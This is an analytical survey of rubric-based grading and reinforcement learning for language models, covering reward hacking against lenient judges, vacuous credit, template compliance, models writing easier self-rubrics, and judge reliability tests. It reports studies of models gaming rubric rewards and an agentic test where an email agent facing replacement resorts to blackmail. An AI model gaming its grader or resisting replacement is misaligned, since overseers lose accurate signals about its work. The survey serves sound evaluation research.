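Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, measured how much scores rise when the rubric is in the prompt. They gave four small Qwen models medical and science questions, each with its own weighted criteria. Each model answered once with only the question and once with the criteria as well. The scores are the weighted percentage of criteria that the answers met.

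| Model | Medicine, question only | Medicine, with rubric | Science, question only | Science, with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 27.0 | 71.0 | 31.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.0 | 78.0 | 38.0 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 43.6 | 89.8 | 47.1 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 48.4 | 91.6 | 51.5 | 83.6 |

The difference, called the rubric-conditioning gap, ranged from 31 to 46 points. In both subjects, the smallest model with the rubric outscored the largest model without it.

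Some of this gain is probably better work. Zhu and Lazar argued that models leave out considerations they have learned about, and a rubric would prompt models to include them. But criteria written for one medical question often contain facts, and a model can copy a fact from the rubric without understanding why it matters. The copied fact makes the answer more useful to the patient but isn't evidence of the model's judgment. A model can also add a phrase that raises its score without making the answer more useful. Rezaei and colleagues scored the answers only against the criteria the models had seen, so their figures don't separate these cases.

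In their main experiment, they trained each model to write without the rubric as it would have written with it. The model answered from the question alone, while a frozen copy of the original model processed the same answer with the rubric and computed its own probabilities for each next word. Training moved the model's probabilities towards the copy's. On new questions from the same collections, scores rose by only 2.4 to 11.9 points. The two experiments scored the untrained models differently, so we can't subtract one gain from the other. Still, most of the benefit seems to require having the rubric for the particular question, as we would expect if the criteria were supplying content. The imitation may also have worked poorly for other reasons.

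The five-step template for code reviews contains no facts about the code, so it can help only as a reminder. "Weigh the evidence" might prompt a model to run the function on 250 records or just to write a paragraph about evidence, and either would raise the score.

A rubric can also influence writing indirectly, through feedback. Rao and Callison-Burch had Llama 3.1 8B write peer reviews of ten scientific papers and graded them on ten criteria. With a vague one-line instruction, the reviews averaged 0.47 out of 1. Another model then rewrote the instruction after seeing which criteria the reviews had failed, and the average rose to 0.85, slightly above the 0.82 reached with an expert's instructions. When a different model graded a fresh set of reviews, the scores were 0.58 with the vague instruction, 0.74 with the rewritten one and 0.78 with the expert's. Ten papers are too few to rank the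 rewritten instruction against the expert's, but the improvement over the vague instruction was less than half as large with the second grader. Both graders used the same ten criteria, so we can't tell from these scores whether the reviews improved in ways the rubric doesn't mention.

### The same worry in schools

Teachers had this worry long before anyone gave a rubric to a language model. Mabry (1999), in *Writing to the Rubric*, acknowledged that standardising writing assessments makes scoring more reliable, but counted the assessments' effects on writing among the lingering harms of standardised testing. Newkirk (2000) complained that state tests were pushing American teachers towards "prompt-and-rubric teaching" that bypassed the act of composing. Torrance (2007) used "criteria compliance" for a similar development in colleges and workplace training, where meeting the assessment criteria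 could replace learning.

These are mostly arguments about teaching, and the experimental evidence is more mixed. In *The Effects of Instructional Rubrics on Learning to Write*, one group of eighth-grade students received rubrics for three essays and another group wrote the same essays without them. The students with rubrics could name more of the criteria, but they scored higher on average on only one of the three essays, which suggests that knowing the criteria was partly separate from writing well.

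### How training on a rubric works

A student sees a rubric a few times a year. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a model gets feedback on thousands of prompts. For each prompt it writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and a judge marks every answer on every criterion. The weighted share of criteria met becomes the answer's reward, R. The most common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

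advantage of answer i = (Rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If an answer earns a point for a heading and other answers in the group miss that point, the model will write that heading more often, whether or not it helps a reader.

A model's developer may have trained it on rubric scores, and habits from that training may then affect how it fills in a user's rubric template, even though putting a rubric in a prompt doesn't itself train the model.

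### New credits that a stronger panel rejected

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied how much of a rising reward reflects better answers. Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving what it was meant to encourage. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they did one training run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

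A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers on the same criteria but had no influence on training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92 percent in both fields.

Every 25 steps, the researchers picked out the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met, and calculated

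exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all new credits).

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected about two-thirds of what the model appeared to have just learned. This is a cautious estimate because it counts only unanimous rejections. Larger models did no better. For versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rejection rate also began near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

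The rate is a proportion, so it could rise merely because the model had run out of real improvements. But results on the medical test HealthBench suggest that the answers did get worse. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at its last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. The panel can also be wrong, although its members agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

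Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each of the 53,447 rejected credits, then grouped the descriptions. The examples in this table apply their categories to the code review.

| Judge's error | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | "Tests full and incomplete batches" passes, but the review tested only full ones |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | "Gives the output for 250 records" passes because the review says that batching works |
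| Matches too loosely | 29.4% | "Identifies the lost records" passes because the review discusses customer records |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but they were spread across the categories in nearly the same proportions. In every category, a judge accepts text that comes close to meeting the requirement but doesn't meet it. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models in training produced long evaluations of their own answers that fooled the judge. A self-applied rubric asks for such an evaluation, so one that fools the judge would be hard to notice.

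They also found a warning sign that needs no judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how probable those answers were for the same model without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it.

The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model learns to write as though it had seen the rubric. Within each run, its correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's own scores kept rising almost to the end, so they gave no reason to stop. The gap is useful for deciding when to stop training, but it can't be used to detect a fault in the rubric, because the panel's score is itself a rubric score.

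### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the rubric separately by having the three panel members compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge against answers from the untrained model, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they did not.

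On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher on completeness but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance, 2.91 lower on conciseness and 1.02 lower on overall quality. Training with the strong judge instead of the weak one reduced the loss of overall quality by more than half in both subjects but did not remove it.

This probably happens because it is easier for a rubric to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2 percent of the rubric weight was on criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6 percent was on criteria that check whether claims are true or forbid something. During training, the share of presence criteria the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6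 percent. Answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not retrain the model on a rebalanced rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did test a different way of adding up the marks, which recovered only part of the loss.

Judges without a rubric also make mistakes, as they did in RubricBench, where many of the misleading pairs had a longer, worse answer. Here the judges preferred the shorter answers, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain the result. But a judge without a rubric may not notice that a short medical answer omits an important warning. The judges also rated conciseness along with overall quality, so an answer's length may have lowered its other ratings. No doctors compared the answers. The disagreement shows that a rubric score and an overall judgment can move in opposite directions,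 but it doesn't establish that the overall judgment was right on all 78.4 percent of prompts.

### Credit for content that isn't there

One way to test whether a mark depends on the required content is to delete that content and grade the answer again. Fan and Yoon (2026) did this in *MetaRubric* with 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each answer. One removed everything the criterion required and kept the generic statements, and the other did the reverse.

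| Judge | Credit kept after deleting required content | Credit kept after deleting generic statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

A judge that responded only to the required content would have been near 0 in the first column and 100 in the second. The required content did matter, more so for the newer judge, but the judges still gave most of the credit without it. Some answers may never have contained the required content, leaving little to delete. The editing model may also have left traces of it, which would make the judges look worse than they are.

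Fan and Yoon call these awards *vacuous credit*. In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge marks the criterion as met.

A single undeserved credit can reverse what the model learns from an answer. Suppose four code reviews deserve rewards of 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. The average is 0.55, so training should encourage the first two and discourage the others. If the judge wrongly gives the last review another 0.2, its reward becomes 0.7 and the average becomes 0.6. Training now encourages the last review and no longer encourages the two best ones, which score exactly the average.

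Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with each of these judges. The training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger judges declined.

### Sub-scores that fall as the total rises

The total score can also rise while scores on some criteria fall, even when the judge marks that fall correctly. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, sorted the criteria for chat answers into five groups, such as factual reliability and communication style, and followed each group's score during training. The total kept rising, but the score for communication style stalled, and scores on its conciseness criteria fell steadily. The model was listing redundant or irrelevant content to meet more of the other criteria, and those gains outweighed the loss in conciseness. A user who saw only the total would think the answers had improved.

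Xia and colleagues address this by comparing answers within each group of criteria. They convert each group score into standard deviations above or below the average of the competing answers, then weight every group equally. This prevents an answer from winning mainly by collecting points in the groups with the most criteria.

### Which remedies work?

Rubric dropout is a simpler remedy that removes a random part of the rubric at each training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria to keep the comparison fair. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion is then rewarded only some of the time. On average, dropout doesn't change which answers training favours, but it adds noise, especially to answers whose lead depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition about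 why dropout helps, not as a proven mechanism.

They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked the answers with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench, the average score from Sonnet late in training was 28.2 without dropout and 30.1 with dropout removing about half the criteria. On ResearchQA, a test of research questions, it was 50.4 without dropout and 57.4 with it. Peak scores were about the same with and without dropout, so dropout mainly slowed the later decline. On ResearchQA, scores fell 21.5 points from their peak without dropout and still fell 16.4 with it.

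The answers written late in training without dropout were close to pure template compliance. They consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. In the science run, all of them reached the length limit. Yet in the late stages of medical training, the average reward was 98.0 percent without dropout and 97.6 percent with it, so the reward did not reflect the difference.

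Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50 percent chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which improved the results further. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the competing answers made the results worse. On HealthBench-Hard, a published method that does this scored 27.0, compared with 28.2 with no intervention.

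Xia and colleagues compared dropout with their own method by training Qwen3-4B for 600 steps. The table gives average scores over the last third of training.

| Training reward | Arena-Hard (chat) | ResearchQA (science) | GPQA Diamond (science) | HealthBench (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 61.8 | 60.7 | 36.4 | 34.6 |
| Ordinary rubric score | 67.4 | 79.6 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
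| Dropout, 30% | 68.7 | 81.8 | 43.9 | 55.5 |
| Dropout, 50% | 69.5 | 81.4 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
| Balanced groups | 72.5 | 83.2 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

A different research team found that dropout helped on all four tests, which makes Yang and colleagues' finding more credible. Balancing the groups helped more than dropout in chat and science, where the weights had been most uneven, and about as much in medicine. Even training on the ordinary rubric score beat no training on every test. GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions with known answers, so a lenient judge can't explain the gain there. Training on a rubric can improve real performance while teaching the model to exploit the rubric.

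Fan and Yoon's remedy for vacuous credit is to score each criterion by the lowest of three ratings from the judge, which cover whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content and whether the evidence supports it. The method also revises vague criteria during training, for example by changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers, accuracy was 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than with ordinary GRPO, but only 0.2 to 1.8 points higher than with the best of the other versions of the training algorithm, which lacked these changes. Removing the evidence checks alone lowered the score on HealthBench-Hard by 1.2 points.

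Using a better judge reduced false credits the most, cutting the final exploitation rate in medicine from 65 percent to about 20 percent. But a better judge costs more to run, and it can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. Most of these results, including those for dropout, come from one training run per setting, so differences of a point or two may not be repeatable.

### Favourable results and their outside checks

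Some training on rubrics has gone well, though the strength of the evidence depends on how the results were checked. Rao and Callison-Burch trained Qwen3-4B to follow complex instructions, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The average rubric score on 81 prompts not used in training rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and answers became a third shorter, so the gain didn't come from writing more. But they chose the best of ten checkpoints using those same prompts, which inflates the result. A second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored newly written answers and found a gain of 0.023, small enough to be chance. On IFEval, which checks answers with a program, eight of nine instruction types improved or stayed the same, but the overall gain was again not statistically significant. The model improved most on style, phrasing and format, and still failed some content and factual criteria.

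Unlike the model in that experiment, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 graded its own answers during training, according to the company's 2025 technical report. It used rubrics to compare its answers to open-ended requests, and its preferences became rewards. Moonshot kept updating the model's grading with results from tasks that a program can verify. This checks the grading against known answers in subjects such as mathematics and code, but the model's standard for essays is still extrapolated from those tasks. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a study of AI research assistants that raised the concern that gains on self-graded rubrics from such training may not carry over to stronger judges.

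*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) went further and used one model, Qwen 3.6-27B, for every step. The model started from a document describing how it should behave, then wrote ethical dilemmas and rubrics for them, answered the dilemmas and judged its own answers. The only outside check was a set of existing safety tests not used in training. On AgentHarm, which measures how far a model carries out harmful requests, the score fell from 22.6 to 14.8. On Agentic Misalignment, where an email agent facing replacement can resort to blackmail or worse, the misconduct rate fell from 79.1 to 3.8 percent.

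These are large changes on tasks unlike the training dilemmas, and they are hard to explain as template compliance. But the rubrics may explain only a small part of them. The best results came from a version in which the model imitated good answers that were written with the behaviour document in view and selected using the self-scores. A comparison model that imitated its own answers, also written with the document in view but with simpler prompts and no rubrics, reached 11.6 percent on Agentic Misalignment. The researchers also note that models may recognise when they are taking a safety test.

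Another approach is to reward the model for scoring itself accurately, as *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) does for mathematical proofs. It first trains a separate verifier to find faults in proofs, with a further check for faults that the verifier has invented. It then rewards the model that writes the proofs for finding and correcting problems in its own work before finishing.

A simplified version shows why this changes the incentive. Suppose a proof's true score t is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the model gives itself a score s between 0 and 1. If the reward is s, the model should always claim 1. If the reward is 1 − |s − t| and the model thinks the proof has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

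p·s + (1 − p)(1 − s).

If the proof has a 0.3 chance of being correct, claiming 1 earns 0.3 on average and claiming 0 earns 0.7, so the model does best by claiming 0. This rule rewards the model for honestly reporting whether the proof is more likely right or wrong, but not for reporting how confident it is, because claiming 0.3 earns only 0.58 on average. Penalizing the squared error instead would make 0.3 the best claim.

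Any such reward is only as good as the source of t. DeepSeekMath-V2 takes t from a trained verifier, and the model's strong results in competition mathematics provide an outside check. Those results show that the model writes good proofs, but not necessarily that its self-scores are accurate. The method also depends on a verifier that can find the faults, which the developer of a code-review template may not have.

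*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) compared self-grading with outside grading on tasks where success can be verified. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on scores it gave itself, using its own rubrics, succeeded on 72.3 percent of tasks. This was close to the 73.1 percent it reached when a much larger model, Kimi, wrote the rubrics and did the scoring. Training the small model to write rubrics that matched verified successes and failures raised its success rate to 74.8 percent, but rewarding rubrics merely for spreading the scores apart made results worse.

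### When a self-written rubric becomes too easy

A model rewarded for meeting its own criteria can succeed by writing better answers or by writing easier criteria. In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write a rubric and then an answer in the same response, which is close to how people use self-applied rubrics. A separately trained verifier scored the answer on the model's own rubric and on a reference rubric, and the reward combined the two scores. Yu and colleagues added a bonus for having close to ten criteria, to discourage the model from writing a few trivial ones.

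Without that bonus, the model wrote shorter rubrics. On EvalAgent, which tests open-ended tasks using criteria drawn from expert advice, the average number of criteria per rubric fell from 8.3 to 4.5, and the share of the test's criteria that answers met fell from 50.1 to 45.6 percent. Rubrics also shrank on two tests of explicit instructions, but scores hardly changed. When asked to describe an artwork, the model wrote only two broad criteria, each of which merged several requirements. The shorter rubrics gave the model less guidance on tasks with many requirements, though they weren't always easier to satisfy.

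Yu and colleagues also tried training without the reference rubric in the reward. The model still improved at following instructions, but its rubrics became worse for judging other answers. A judge using them chose the best answer 68.1 percent of the time, compared with 71.7 percent for rubrics written before this stage of training and 74.6 percent for those from a model trained only on the reference rubric.

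The same experiment shows how much a model's score on its own rubric can differ from its score on an outside test. On IFBench, a demanding test of instruction following, the model's average score on its own criteria rose from 60 to 75 percent, while the share of the test's instructions it followed rose from 19 to 28 percent. Part of the gap is legitimate, since the model's rubrics also include general qualities that are easier to achieve than the test's instructions. The model did improve, but anyone relying on its own rubric would have greatly overestimated how many of the instructions it followed.

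A minimum number of criteria doesn't prevent this, because a model can write ten easy ones. SIGMA used a stricter rule. It had the model answer both dilemmas in each new pair and rejected the pair unless at least one answer failed a criterion. A developer could do the same with a self-written rubric for code reviews by first trying it on a few reviews known to be bad. If the review that lost the last 50 records passes every criterion, the rubric is too easy.

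## Tests that separate judgment from template compliance

A review known to be bad may fail a rubric only because it skipped some steps. To find out what affects a self-score, an evaluator has to vary the judgment and the template one at a time.

### Four versions of the same review

The evaluator prepares four reviews of the change to the batch function, two that complete the five-step template and two that ignore it. In each pair, one review points out the lost records and rejects the change, while the other doesn't mention them and approves it. We already have the polished review that approves the change and the two-sentence review that rejects it. The evaluator adds a polished review that reports the output for 250 records and rejects the change, and a short one that reads, "Approve. The new code is shorter and passes every test."

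The model then scores all four with its usual rubric. Here are three invented patterns it might produce.

| Version of the review | Score follows the template | Score follows judgment | Grader needs the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete template, right | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Complete template, wrong | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| No template, right | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| No template, wrong | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Reviews that pass at 8 | Both with the template | Both that are right | Only the right one with the template |

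For the scores 9, 8, 6 and 5, the average effects are

template effect = ½[(9 − 6) + (8 − 5)] = 3

judgment effect = ½[(9 − 8) + (6 − 5)] = 1.

The squared distances of the four scores from their mean of 7 add up to 10. The template accounts for 3² = 9 of that, or 90 percent of the variance between versions, and judgment accounts for the remaining 1² = 1. With a pass mark of 8, both completed templates pass and both short reviews fail. One review in each group is right, so passing gives no information about correctness.

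A valid grader would give scores like 9, 4, 8 and 3. The judgment effect is then 5 and the template effect 1, so judgment explains 96 percent of the variance, and the two correct reviews pass at the same mark as before. In the last pattern, the grader recognises the mistake only when the review sets out its evidence, which would give a developer a good reason to keep the template.

Even the grader that follows the template gives the right polished review one point more than the wrong one. If every review followed the template, a pass mark of 9 would separate right reviews from wrong ones, though the two-sentence review would still fail. But if each grading had a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, a right review would outscore a wrong one only 76 percent of the time.

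The share of variance also depends on which versions the evaluator writes. A glaring bug will produce a larger judgment effect than a subtle one, and removing the whole template will produce a larger template effect than removing one step. The evaluator should therefore report the four average scores and the pass rates along with the share of variance.

### Keeping the comparison fair

Both right reviews in this example reject the change, so a grader that scored rejections higher regardless of their reasoning would appear to have good judgment. Half of the code changes in the test should therefore be sound, with right reviews that approve them and wrong reviews that reject them over an imaginary fault.

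Completed templates are also longer than two-sentence reviews. A long review without the template's headings and steps would show whether the template or just the length raises the model's scores. The two polished reviews should be equally long and state the same confidence.

One code change can't support a general conclusion. Testing 40 changes, with four versions of each and three gradings per version, requires 480 gradings. If the judgment effect had a standard deviation of 2 points across changes, its average would have a standard error of about 0.3 points, small enough to distinguish a 1-point effect from none.

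The model would grade these versions in new prompts, and it wouldn't have written all of them. Since GPT-5 ranked patches less accurately in the response that contained them, good results in a new prompt may overstate how well a model grades its work in the response where it wrote it. The evaluator can check this by asking the model for many reviews, some with the template and some without, and having it score each one as it finishes. Sorting the reviews later by template use and correctness gives the same four groups, all written by the model. The groups may differ in difficulty, because wrong reviews will tend to come from harder changes.

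### What happens when a judge sees the reasoning

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) made a similar comparison, using written reasoning instead of a template. Models answered 500 questions from Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions with known answers. Judges then saw either the answer alone or the answer with the reasoning that led to it, and said whether they were certain the answer was correct.

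DeepSeek-V3.1 got 46 percent of the questions right. The table shows the percentage of its right answers and the percentage of its wrong answers that each judge accepted, recalculated from the published results.

| Judge | Right, answer only | Wrong, answer only | Right, with reasoning | Wrong, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74 | 23 | 98 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 17 | 97 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 78 | 18 | 98 | 94 |
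| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92 | 12 | 78 | 63 |

Every judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when shown the reasoning. For GPT-4o, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers shrank from 77 percentage points to 9. DeepSeek accepted nearly all of its own answers.

The weaker Qwen3-8B wrote less persuasive reasoning. Claude accepted 29 percent of Qwen's wrong answers without the reasoning and only 8 percent with it. Tu and colleagues take such results as evidence that strong judges can use reasoning to find errors. But Claude's acceptance of right answers also fell, from 91 to 56 percent, so the gap between the two rates narrowed from 62 points to 48. Claude had mostly become stricter, which raised its overall accuracy from 76 to 84 percent because 77 percent of the answers were wrong. Of the three strong judges, only DeepSeek separated right answers from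 wrong ones better with Qwen's reasoning than without it.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 94 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers were right. When the same model judged them with the reasoning in view, it accepted 99 percent of them, and its accuracy as a judge rose from 75 to 95 percent. A judge that accepted every answer would have been 94 percent accurate, so an evaluator needs plenty of both right and wrong answers and should report separate rates for each.

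Qwen3-8B also judged some of its answers in the same response in which it wrote them, and accepted 61.4 percent. It accepted 61.7 percent when it saw its answers and reasoning in a new prompt, and 53.7 percent when it saw the answers alone. For this small model, the acceptance rate depended more on whether it saw the reasoning than on whether it had just written that reasoning.

In another experiment, the researchers put four true but irrelevant facts, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, at the start of the reasoning. The answers stayed the same, with 45 percent correct, but GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49 to 18 percent and DeepSeek's from 24 to 1 percent. A digression could justify some suspicion, but not the rejection of nearly every correct answer. The judges had to give their verdicts without reasoning first, and all are more than a year old, so newer judges that can check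 the answer may do better.

### Why an evaluator needs both S and R

The four versions can also be used to calculate two measures defined by Chen and colleagues, invariance (S) and construct sensitivity (R). Suppose the construct is correct judgment, the pass mark is 8, and the versions score 9 and 8 with the template and 6 and 5 without it. Removing the template should not change the verdict, but it turns both passes into fails, so S = 0. Replacing a right judgment with a wrong one should change the verdict, but it never does, so R = 0. If the construct is template compliance, the same verdicts give S = 1 and R = 1, so by both measures the grader is a perfect test of template compliance.

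Neither a high R nor a high S is enough on its own to show judgment. A judge that changes its verdict after any edit has R = 1, and one that never changes its verdict has S = 1. Averaging R and S doesn't help, because both judges would score 0.5.

S and R also depend on the pass mark. In our example, raising it from 8 to 9 raises both to 0.5 for correct judgment, although the scores haven't changed. To compare judges fairly, Chen and colleagues asked each one for a graded score and chose a cut-off at which S was at least 0.90. Their averages of S = 0.945 and R = 0.319 come from these cut-offs.

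R ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. When Haiku graded the same sentence twice, the two grades matched only 41 percent of the time. Without S, we couldn't rule out that its high R came from this instability. But its S was 0.917, so edits that should have made no difference changed its verdict only about 8 percent of the time.

The judges noticed edits that widened what a claim covered more than edits that made it firmer. Average R was 0.383 for the widening edits and 0.262 for the firming edits, and it was higher for the widening edits with all seven judges. For example, turning "some" into "all" changed 44.5 percent of verdicts, while deleting a hedge such as "may" changed only 21 percent. If self-graders are similar, a model could overstate its certainty in a review with little effect on its score.

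These figures all concern one construct, overclaiming in scientific statements, so they may not hold for code reviews. S also excludes edits that add length. Chen and colleagues had planned two such edits, but their three annotators didn't agree well enough on whether these preserved the claim. Some of the padding, such as "as is well known", had added a claim. The study therefore doesn't show whether longer text changes the verdict, and added length is one of the main ways a completed template could raise a score.

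Chen and colleagues did not run several of the planned analyses. They report in the abstract that asking for accuracy has opposite effects on the two kinds of overclaiming, but list those effects as unmeasured in the experimental section. They also had not yet tested whether combining several judges or repeated verdicts improves R. Their proof that S and R can vary independently doesn't settle this, because a method could still improve both in practice.

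### How far can surface features go?

An evaluator might instead compare a judge's verdicts with existing human labels. High agreement is good evidence only if a judge couldn't reach it from the surface of the text alone. Chen and colleagues tested whether simple predictors could identify which of two answers was labeled as better, using the answers' length, counts of features such as punctuation and digits, or short sequences of characters.

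| Label set | Labels that the surface predictor matched (%) |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7 |
| RewardBench | 62.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4 |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4 |

The paper reports a range of 55 to 67 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. It says the range covers five public label sets, but the fifth rates single answers and so has no comparable figure. RewardBench's designers tried to stop longer answers from winning and overcorrected, so choosing the shorter answer matches the label 59.7 percent of the time. RM-Bench did best, probably because its designers deliberately varied the style of every answer, much as the four-version test varies the template.

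A label that matches surface features such as length can still be correct. People may prefer longer answers because they are more complete. But a predictor that ignores meaning could agree with 67 percent of MT-Bench's votes, so the same agreement from a judge wouldn't show that it had considered what the answers mean.

The same method works on self-scores. A developer can train a predictor on the length, headings and stock phrases of a few hundred reviews, then test how well it predicts the self-scores of other reviews. If these surface features predict most of the variation, the developer should compare right and wrong reviews that look alike. If the right ones still get higher self-scores, the scores contain some information about judgment.

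### Checking scores against outcomes

The four-version test shows what a score responds to, but not how often the model will pass bad work in practice. To measure that, the evaluator needs to know how real tasks turned out. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric written using such outcomes. One model with 7 billion parameters both carried out the tasks and judged the attempts. On τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, a program checks the final state of a database to decide whether each attempt succeeded.

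Starting from attempts with known outcomes, a search procedure repeatedly revised the text of the rubric and kept versions whose verdicts agreed better with those outcomes. The judge then applied the final rubric to new tasks without seeing the outcomes. The main measure was

false-pass rate = (failed attempts that the judge passes) / (all failed attempts).

The false-pass rate was 0.173 with a generic rubric and 0.115 with the new one. Quinn and colleagues describe the drop as roughly half, but it is a third. It comes from three attempts that the generic rubric passed and the new one correctly failed. If the rubrics were equally good, three differences would all favour the same rubric a quarter of the time. Quinn and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement in overall agreement was not statistically significant. They present the lower false-pass rate as the more important result, but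 it comes from the same three attempts.

One reason to measure false passes separately is that a false pass can put a broken agent into use, whereas a false fail usually requires only another attempt. The evaluator should still report both the false-pass and false-fail rates, because a judge can get a false-pass rate of zero by failing everything.

Outcomes can also show which criteria are useful. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents RuHarness, a system that improves the prompts, tools and memory around a model. A judge reads the record of each attempt and marks every criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable, without being told whether the attempt succeeded. The system then compares the marks with the outcomes and discards criteria that rarely apply, miss the failures, or flag successes and failures alike.

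Hiding the outcome from the judge prevents hindsight from influencing the marks. A judge told that a review missed a bug will easily conclude that the review failed to weigh the evidence. These invented results illustrate what the method might produce for code reviews.

| Criterion | Met in right reviews (%) | Met in wrong reviews (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a confidence | 98 | 97 | 1 |
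| Answers an objection | 90 | 93 | −3 |
| Reports the output for an input that the tests don't cover | 70 | 15 | 55 |

The developer should keep the last criterion and could drop the others without losing much. The method based on item response theory could have dropped the last criterion and kept the others, because it compared criteria with one another and most of them measured the template.

With RuHarness, agents using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B succeeded on 53.7 percent of new tasks on average, compared with 49.2 percent for the best competing method and 44.2 percent for the original agent. The same model did the tasks and the judging, so the result is encouraging for self-grading that uses outcomes. But these comparisons test the whole system, so they don't show how much the hidden outcomes contributed.

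### When experts disagree about the answer

In the tests so far, someone knew which answers were right. Many people want a self-score because they don't know, and sometimes experts don't either. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave three qualified examiners and 26 models the same 15 essay answers on Thai law to grade, along with the question, the official grading rules and a model answer.

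Under the grading rules, the score depends on both whether the conclusion is correct and how good the reasoning is. A correct conclusion with unusable reasoning gets 0 or 1 out of 10, less than the 2 to 4 points for a wrong conclusion with good reasoning. A correct conclusion with good reasoning gets 7 or 8.

In three answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion about a company director's authority but didn't cite the decisive section of the law, an exception that protects people who act in good faith. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The three most closely studied models gave 5.5 to 7, and all their written justifications named the missing section.

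The graders saw the same omission but classed it differently. On one answer, the strict examiner called the reasoning unusable, the other examiners called it good, and the three models called it acceptable. The rules don't specify how much the missing citation should lower the grade. Lin found that judges agreed well once they had an official answer, but here the graders couldn't tell from the official answer how serious the omission was.

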